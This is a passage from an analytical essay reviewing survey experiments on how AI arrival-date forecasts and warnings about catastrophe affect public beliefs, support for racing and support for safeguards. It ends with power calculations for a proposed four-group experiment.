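Suppose the 2026 passage moved the expected date by 0.1 standard deviations and support for a basic income by zero, give or take 0.11. Dividing by 0.1 gives the estimated effect of moving the expected date by a full standard deviation, which is zero, give or take 1.1. That range includes both no effect and a very large one. If the passage had moved the expected date by a full standard deviation, the estimate would be zero, give or take 0.11, and we could say with some confidence that the expected date has little effect on support.

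Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Respondents may have disbelieved the forecasts they were shown, or they may have agreed with them beforehand. The median respondent in the Sentience Institute's 2023 survey already expected artificial general intelligence within two years, and someone with that view learns little from a forecast of 2026. But the 2060 forecast should then have pushed their expectations later. Confidence about their own jobs may also have made people's beliefs hard to change. Reviewing earlier research in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2021) noted that American workers tend to believe that many jobs will go but their own is safe. The correlation between workers' forecasts and some economic forecasts was as low as 0.11. Such confidence can't be the whole explanation, because Menon and Zhang also asked about other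 people's jobs.

Construal level theory suggests another possibility, that an early date has two effects that could cancel out. It makes the event seem closer in time, but if the date sounds far-fetched, it also makes the event seem less likely, which the theory treats as another kind of distance. Menon and Zhang acknowledged that they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts, so this is only a guess.

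Research on climate messages has had a similar problem. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised climate messages in a randomised experiment and found no overall effect in its main analyses. It also found little evidence that the letters changed how socially distant or uncertain the future seemed to readers. If a message doesn't make an event seem closer, its failure to change policy views is weak evidence about whether closeness affects those views.

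Ashkinaze and colleagues did make remote events feel closer. Their participants wrote short stories about their own lives with help from an AI system that had information about their circumstances. In one experiment, with 1,007 people, the story was about waiting 14 months for a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In another, with 894 people, it was about a cyberattack on satellites. Writing a story made the event feel closer than reading an expert-written one on the same subject, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Support for related policies rose by only 0.16 standard deviations on science funding but by 0.54 on satellite security.

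So the same change in closeness can go with very different changes in policy views. Part of the difference may come from measurement, because Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced two attitude questions with seven more sensitive ones for the satellite study. They made events more personal rather than earlier, so we still don't know how a believable date would affect policy views.

Menon and Zhang's experiment was about employment, not catastrophe, which would limit what it shows about catastrophic risk even if everyone had believed the dates. People can hope to retire before AI takes their job, or to retrain afterwards, but neither plan helps with extinction. All three passages also described a harm. Nobody read that AI would arrive soon and be wonderful, or only that it would arrive soon and be very powerful, which is the incomplete message that worried Karnofsky. The experiment therefore can't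 show whether a short timeline without a warning makes people want to race to build AI.

### What other messages about automation changed

Zhang had found similar results before. In a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Zhang reported three experiments in which raising awareness of workplace automation neither reduced opposition to globalisation nor increased support for policies to prepare workers. In one survey experiment, American workers read news articles about the threat to jobs in general and to their own. The articles didn't change their support for a larger welfare state or a basic income.

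These messages didn't vary the date, but the results make it less likely that disbelief is the only obstacle. People can accept that automation threatens jobs and still not want a basic income, perhaps because they dislike the policy or doubt that the government could run it. But Zhang described another American experiment, by Lekalake and colleagues, in which information about automation raised support for a basic income among low-skilled workers.

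An average effect of zero can also hide real effects in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave Germans and Americans scientific information about automation and jobs. The information made people less worried overall, but it shifted their policy preferences in opposite directions depending on what they had believed beforehand. A 2030 forecast could work the same way, because it is sooner than expected for someone who thought AI would arrive in 2060 and later than expected for someone who thought it would arrive next year.

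Messages about what AI will do had larger effects. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 (*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, 2026). They randomly assigned people to read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one raised it by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

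On a yes-or-no question that 64% of people answer yes, a 6.7-point difference is about 0.14 standard deviations. An experiment with 610 people per group would detect an effect of that size about two times in three. So Menon and Zhang could have missed an effect on policy as large as the one Battiston and colleagues got from a speech written to alarm people.

The statements included policy promises as well as descriptions of the future, so it is harder to tell what changed people's minds. For example, the pessimistic speaker promised to protect workers, and some readers may have liked the promise without becoming more worried. The effects on particular policies were also less clear-cut, since all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education.

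Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, who showed workers videos of language models doing the most common core task in their own occupation. The videos, which presented an immediate, concrete threat, affected support for restrictive policies, such as a tax on automation and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. If changing AI's predicted arrival date works the same way, Menon and Zhang were more likely to find an effect on support for limits to automation than for a basic income, though they found no effect on either.

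An 11-country survey from spring 2024 varied AI's effects on employment instead. According to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026), demand for strict rules on workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. Policy views seem to depend more on AI's effects than on when it arrives. But these studies differ in their countries, questions and messages, so a proper comparison would require an experiment that varied both AI's arrival date and its effects.

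### An experiment on both beliefs

No experiment published by early December 2026 seems to have varied how soon AGI is said to arrive and measured either belief in catastrophe or support for racing, though one may be under way. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, a registered experiment, uses six messages, including one on job disruption and one on geopolitical competition, but none about dates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) recorded risk estimates from 89 attendees at a Harvard event, but didn't vary the date either.

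A suitable experiment would combine two dates with two messages about danger, and assign people at random to one of four groups:

| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Near date | Some experts expect AGI within about two years | The same forecast, plus an explanation of how AGI could cause a catastrophe |
| Far date | Some experts expect AGI around 2050 | The same forecast, plus the same explanation |

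Both statements would be true, since the AI Futures Project's forecast is close to the first date and the median LEAP expert's is close to the second. The passages should attribute both dates to "some experts", because quoting a company executive for one and a forecasting panel for the other would vary the source as well as the date. The groups without a warning should read a neutral text of the same length. All four passages should define AGI in the same words.

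Americans may find a near date easier to believe now than in March 2024. In the autumn 2025 survey reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 49% thought that somebody would develop expert-level AI within two years. But a two-year forecast is not new to those people, and they may not believe a forecast of 2050. A small pilot could test which dates change expectations.

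After reading, everyone would answer four kinds of question:

1. when they expect AGI, with "never" as an option;
2. how likely a stated catastrophe would be if it arrived;
3. how much they support building AI faster, including racing another country to build it first;
4. how much they support safeguards, such as independent testing before release.

Speed and safeguards need separate questions because a person might want both. It would also be worth making people choose between them. Lundgren and Tallberg's paired proposals, some putting safety first and others innovation, are a good model, and they were shown after the general questions about AI. The questions about speed should use a scale. In the October 2026 poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), only 8% said AI was developing too slowly and 27% said the pace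 was about right. With so few people in favour of going faster, a warning could hardly reduce the number who say yes to a yes-or-no question.

Ideally, the experiments would also measure what people do. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, about 43% said they would sign a petition about AI, but only around 3% of the sample signed one when given a link.

If Karnofsky is right, the near date should increase support for speed among people who read no warning, and the warning should shrink or remove that increase. If short timelines lead people to prepare, the near date should increase support for safeguards even without a warning. Both could happen in the same experiment.

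### How many people it would need

Suppose we want an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there isn't one. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance moves an estimate. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the false-alarm limit plus 0.84 for the 80%.)

To find the overall effect of the date, we compare everybody who read the near date with everybody who read the far one. With *N* people in total, each side has *N*/2, and the standard error is 2/√*N* standard deviations. For an effect of 0.1,

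0.1 = 2.8 × 2/√*N*, so *N* = 56² ≈ 3,100

The more important question is whether the warning changes what the date does. Suppose the near date raises support for speed by 0.1 without a warning and by nothing with one. The difference between those differences, which statisticians call an interaction, is 0.1. It depends on four averages, each from only a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is 4/√*N*. This is twice as large as before, and since precision grows only with the square root of the sample, the experiment needs four times as many people:

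*N* = 112² ≈ 12,500

A study of 3,100 people would have only about a 29% chance of detecting that interaction. Even testing the simpler claim, that a near date without a warning raises support for speed by 0.1, would require about 6,300 people across the four groups, because the half who read the warning don't count towards that comparison.

These numbers are far above what researchers usually plan for. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a registered trial that received ethics approval in June 2026, has a target of 1,500 people, with 250 in each main group. With two groups of 250, researchers can reliably detect a difference of about 0.25 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect of the pessimistic speech in the three-country study.

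Asking about speed and safeguards before the message as well as after it can reduce the sample needed. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the first explains about half of the variation in the second (0.7² = 0.49), and the sample could fall from 12,500 to about 6,400. But people who have just given an opinion may stick to it to stay consistent.

These calculations all assume an effect of 0.1 among everyone who reads the message, so the experiment would need even more people if some readers didn't believe the date. If half the readers ignore the date and the other half respond as expected, the average effect falls to 0.05 and the experiment needs 50,000 people instead of 12,500. Making the dates believable could therefore save more money than any statistical refinement, so the pilot is worth doing carefully.

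A sample of 12,500 would also be large enough to show whether the messages lead more people to expect AI soon and think it safe. If these people made up 12.5% of those who read the far date without a warning, and 15% of those who read the near date without one, the experiment would have slightly more than an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Comparing their support for speed with everyone else's could not show whether their beliefs caused any difference, because the experiment assigns only the messages, and people who dismiss the danger may also differ in their politics or their trust in technology companies. Ashkinaze and colleagues gave the same caution about closeness, which they had measured but not assigned at random.

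## Experiments that vary how the danger is described

Menon and Zhang varied the stated date of AI's arrival and hardly moved opinion. Experiments that varied the description of the danger have had clearer effects, at least on what people say straight afterwards. These experiments test part of Karnofsky's fear that people who hear a warning may remember only that AI is powerful and decide that their own side must build it first.

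### Messages that change belief in catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three experiments run between February and June 2024 with hypotheses registered in advance. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the UK. Some participants saw five headlines, each with its opening lines, about existential threats from AI. Others saw five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone and politics the same across groups.

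Critics of talk about extinction often say that it distracts people from the harms AI already does. To find out, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The existential headlines had these effects (an asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests):

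| Outcome | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | | | +0.31 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| The same, on a 1–10 scale | | | +0.14 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would matter (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

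The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. If all the true effects were zero, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance.

The headlines made people slightly more willing to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The rise of 0.25 on the five-point scale was 6% of the scale's length, and the rise on the ten-point scale was about 3%. The experiments showed no consistent sign of distraction. The −0.42 in the second experiment came closest, but it just missed significance after the correction. It didn't reappear in the third experiment, which Hoes and Gilardi ran partly to check such results.

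Participants in every group thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than existential ones. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which weakens the evidence that they dismiss catastrophe. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and thinks it will probably kill everyone should still give a low answer. Participants also rated existential outcomes as having about the same impact as immediate ones, which is odd if they took "existential" literally.

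The capability question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and people can believe AI is capable of causing something without thinking it will. After the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi noticed that the question might mix likelihood with impact, and they added separate questions. Their main article gives no estimate of how much the headlines changed the perceived likelihood of existential harm, so it shows only a change in what people think AI could do.

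Kestin and Soares asked directly for a probability and used a much longer message. At the Harvard event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent about 13 minutes presenting the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book written with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may capture human values better because they are trained on human writing. Afterward, the audience asked questions.

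Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the mean probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in large jumps.

Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change (percentage points) |
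|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The experts' resistance is consistent with Field's reading test, in which short passages barely changed AI specialists' views, though ten people is a very small sample. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have rated their earlier knowledge lower because the talk had surprised them.

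The audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. Before the talk, their mean estimate was about three times that of the AI researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Because of this self-selection, the audience's figures can't be used to estimate what the public thinks. The size of the shift is also hard to generalize, since people who avoid such talks might reject the argument, or might move further because they have heard less of it.

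The lack of a control group is another reason for doubt. Estimates went up for 29 people and down for six, which is very unlikely to be random drift. But the audience had just heard an hour-long talk from a speaker who plainly wanted them to agree, and some may have raised their estimates to please the speaker, even though they answered anonymously. Newcomers might feel that pressure most, so the pattern by familiarity doesn't rule it out. If another audience had answered the same questions before and after a lecture on an unrelated topic, such as black holes, we would at least know how much people change their answers when asked twice.

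The question also told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Suppose someone sees a 30% chance of that, and thinks the risk would be 10% if governments did intervene. Raising the unimpeded risk from 50% to 70% then raises their overall risk only from 22% to 28%:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, and 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.28

Listeners weren't asked to assume that superintelligence arrives, so their answers don't quite measure conditional risk either. A listener who came away thinking it was more likely to arrive, but no more dangerous than before, should also have given a higher number.

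### Messages that change support for action

People can believe in a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would get people to act. They work for Blue State, the Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to raise public concern about AI. They take extinction seriously but advise campaigners to talk about everyday harms, and they present the test as support for that advice.

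An October 2025 experiment tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question, they saw four messages and picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also scored very well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

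"Mobilise" here means that people predicted a message would move them more than the alternatives on the screen. The method only ranks the messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of the 18 would lead people to write to Congress. People also predict their own activism badly, as Battiston and colleagues found with their petition. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups add a reason for caution about the winning theme, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility rather than a political matter.

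The result also applies to messages about extinction, not to messages about catastrophe in general. A separate theme on weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and best among Trump voters and the oldest respondents, even though an AI-designed plague would also be a catastrophe. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about extinction, and a single message can lower a theme's score, as an unpopular one about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme.

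Trippenbach and colleagues propose several reasons why descriptions of extinction do badly: people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. These explanations are plausible, but they come from research on other subjects, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested them directly on AI.

The strategy of Trippenbach and colleagues depends on a message winning support without changing anyone's belief in catastrophe, so it should suit people who expect AI soon but reject the idea that it will be catastrophic. Parents who are angry about chatbots that harm children might demand testing before release, outside audits and legal liability, all of which would also help against more dangerous systems. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that the campaign might equally end with an age limit on chatbots.

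An experiment that appeared in the journal Science Communication in 2025 suggests that such messages can work. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans, who read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits, a parallel one on its risks, or only a short definition of AI. Both articles covered jobs, health care, public safety and education. Compared with the definition, they had these effects on scales from 1 to 7:

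| | Benefits article | Risks article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have positive effects on daily life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Support for developing AI further | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Importance of federal regulation | No clear effect | +0.21 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | No clear effect | +0.31 |

(The paper gives exactly the same pair of figures for support for development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error.)

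The risks article made people like AI less and want more regulation. The benefits article made them like AI more but didn't detectably reduce their support for regulation. In another experiment, however, a positive message about AI's effects on the environment lowered support for regulation.

The researchers may have enlarged these effects by removing anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. The control group had no article to read, so the remaining readers were probably more attentive than the control group. Comparing the readers of the two articles with each other avoids most of this problem, and their support for development differed by 0.91 points.

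Shorter messages have less effect. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* reports an earlier American experiment in which the negative message was a single sentence that mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who read it, 59% among those who read a positive sentence and 58% among those who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference.

These results don't prove that support can rise while belief in catastrophe stays the same, because the Science Communication experiment asked about AI's effects on ordinary life, not about extinction. But an article about diagnosis and schoolwork is unlikely to have raised support by persuading people that AI will kill everyone.

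### Messages about a race with China

In their 2018 survey of Americans, Zhang and Dafoe tested the competition frame itself. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 report, describes the experiment. Everyone read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the US and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

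- a national security official argued that the US should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China;
- Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war;
- the physicist Stephen Hawking gave the same warning, and called for using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, even if that worsened the race. They also said whether the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

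Musk's warning about competing lowered agreement with military investment by 27%. The other articles, including a second warning about competing and one that urged Americans to compete, did little to change views on military investment or cooperation. No article clearly increased support for cooperation.

That is mildly reassuring, but the design couldn't show much of an effect from the competition frame, because the control group had also read about an arms race and the official's article only added to that. With about 500 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.18 standard deviations but might have missed a smaller one. The effect of Musk's article could also be luck, since three articles and two questions give six chances for a false alarm and about a one in four probability of at least one. Hawking's article described the same danger and had no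 clear effect.

Many respondents saw no conflict between competing and cooperating. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05 across the whole sample, practically zero. It was −0.12 among people who had read Musk's warning (*Appendix C* of the report), so even they only slightly tended to treat the policies as alternatives. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone communicating the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-off.

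American politicians now use the competition frame mainly as an argument against regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz as saying that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation, without "European-style regulations". No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have randomly assigned people to read that argument and measured its effect on their views. The registered trial *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences* could help, because one of its messages is about geopolitical competition.

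Until then, only polls are available. They show the same pattern as those of autumn 2026, in which Americans wanted to lead in AI but gave this goal less weight when they had to choose. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports the main result of a survey from October 2025. In June 2026, Pew Research Center found that 43% called it extremely or very important for the US to lead the world in AI, while 22% called it not too or not at all important. But when pollsters made voters choose in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reported a similar preference from a poll that a coalition of artists and musicians commissioned.

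These polls used different samples, dates and questions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of mentioning China. A single poll could test this properly at little cost. Half of the respondents would read Cruz's argument before choosing between stricter rules and a lead over China, and the other half would choose without reading it.

People's opinions about racing may also be a poor guide to how they would behave in a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) used a game like the one in *Humans Are More Diverse*, in which pairs of players choose between safe and unsafe development. They concluded that unsafe choices came partly from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind, and that attitudes to risk alone could not explain them. The players knew about the danger but, unlike readers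 of a news article, also had a rival to watch.

### Do warnings make people want to race?

To judge Karnofsky's fear, we'd want to know whether each message changed belief in catastrophe, support for policy, or both, and whether the researchers asked about timelines or racing.

| Study | Belief in catastrophe | Policy support | Timelines | Support for racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Rose slightly (what AI could do) | Measured, but not in the main results | Not measured | Not measured |
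| Kestin and Soares | Rose, with no control group | More strong agreement that the risk is a priority | Not measured | Not measured |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Not measured | Ranked messages only | Not measured | Not measured |
| Science Communication experiment | Not measured | Rose after the risks article | Not measured | Support for developing AI fell |
| Zhang and Dafoe | Not measured | No clear rise in support for cooperation | Not measured as part of the test | Military investment fell after one warning |

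Only the Harvard study reports a rise in both belief and something like policy support. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. None of the five studies shows a warning making people more eager to build AI, and the two that come closest to measuring this suggest that warnings make people less eager. This is some evidence that clear warnings don't backfire badly with the general public.

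Karnofsky's story is mostly about warnings that are unclear or half heard, and nobody has tested those. Musk's article said that the race itself could lead to a catastrophic war, which gives readers a reason not to race, and Karnofsky would expect that warning to discourage racing. A fair test would combine near and far dates with either a clear warning or none, and add a group that reads only a vague warning.

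Some of the necessary data may already exist. In their second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also measured how powerful people thought AI was and whether they supported AI governance, and they have put their data online. If the existential headlines raised perceived power much more than support for governance, that would fit the first half of the explanation. Testing whether people who see AI as powerful then conclude "we must build it first" would still require a new question.

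Averages could also miss the people who matter most. Suppose a warning moves one reader in 100 two points towards racing on a five-point scale, and moves the other 99 a tenth of a point away from it. The average falls:

0.01 × 2 − 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ −0.08

This would count as a success in a survey, but the warning may have done more harm than good if the one reader goes on to found an AI company, as Sam Altman did after reading Yudkowsky. Only experiments on investors, officials and engineers could detect such an effect, and even then it would be hard to detect if it is rare.

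Researchers who don't ask about timelines also miss one reason why warnings fail. Among surveyed Americans who disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, 36% said other problems mattered more, about 22% said AI was not a threat *yet*, and only 9% said AI would stay under human control. Another argument about danger may do little to persuade people who think AI is not a threat yet, but they might listen to the same argument if they came to expect AI soon. This is consistent with a 2023 experiment by Choi, in which people saw more risk in AI, but no more benefit, when they read that its effects would come in the near rather than the distant future. If the same is true of AGI, a short timeline would tend to make the public more wary, not more eager.

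### How long the effects last

Participants in all of these studies answered questions immediately or soon after the message, and none of the studies reports contacting them again. Any change in their answers would matter much less if it faded within days than if it lasted until an election.

If the 0.25-point rise from the existential headlines halved every two weeks, it would be about 0.06 points after four weeks. But people usually hear a message more than once. If they saw a similar set of headlines every two weeks, and each set had the same effect, the rise would eventually stay between 0.25 and 0.5 points. Steady news coverage could therefore maintain a belief that a single article can't, although opposing messages, such as Jensen Huang calling a warning complete nonsense, would weaken it. Few participants in these experiments heard such a message the day after reading a warning.

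Search data roughly measure attention. Trippenbach and colleagues show that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk, and that the international summit on AI safety that November had little effect on searches. Yet the share of people who told pollsters they were concerned about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%, so people can stop searching for a risk and still believe in it. The data end a year before the warnings of September 2026.

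Longer messages may have longer-lasting effects. Zhang and Dafoe suggested testing newspaper opinion pieces, which Coppock and colleagues found in 2018 to have lasting effects on opinion, and the Harvard audience had an hour to think about objections. Testing this would require a large sample. Reliably detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 400 people per group. If half the effect remains after a month, about 1,600 people per group would have to answer the second survey. If a third of participants drop out between surveys, each group would need nearly 2,400 people at the start.
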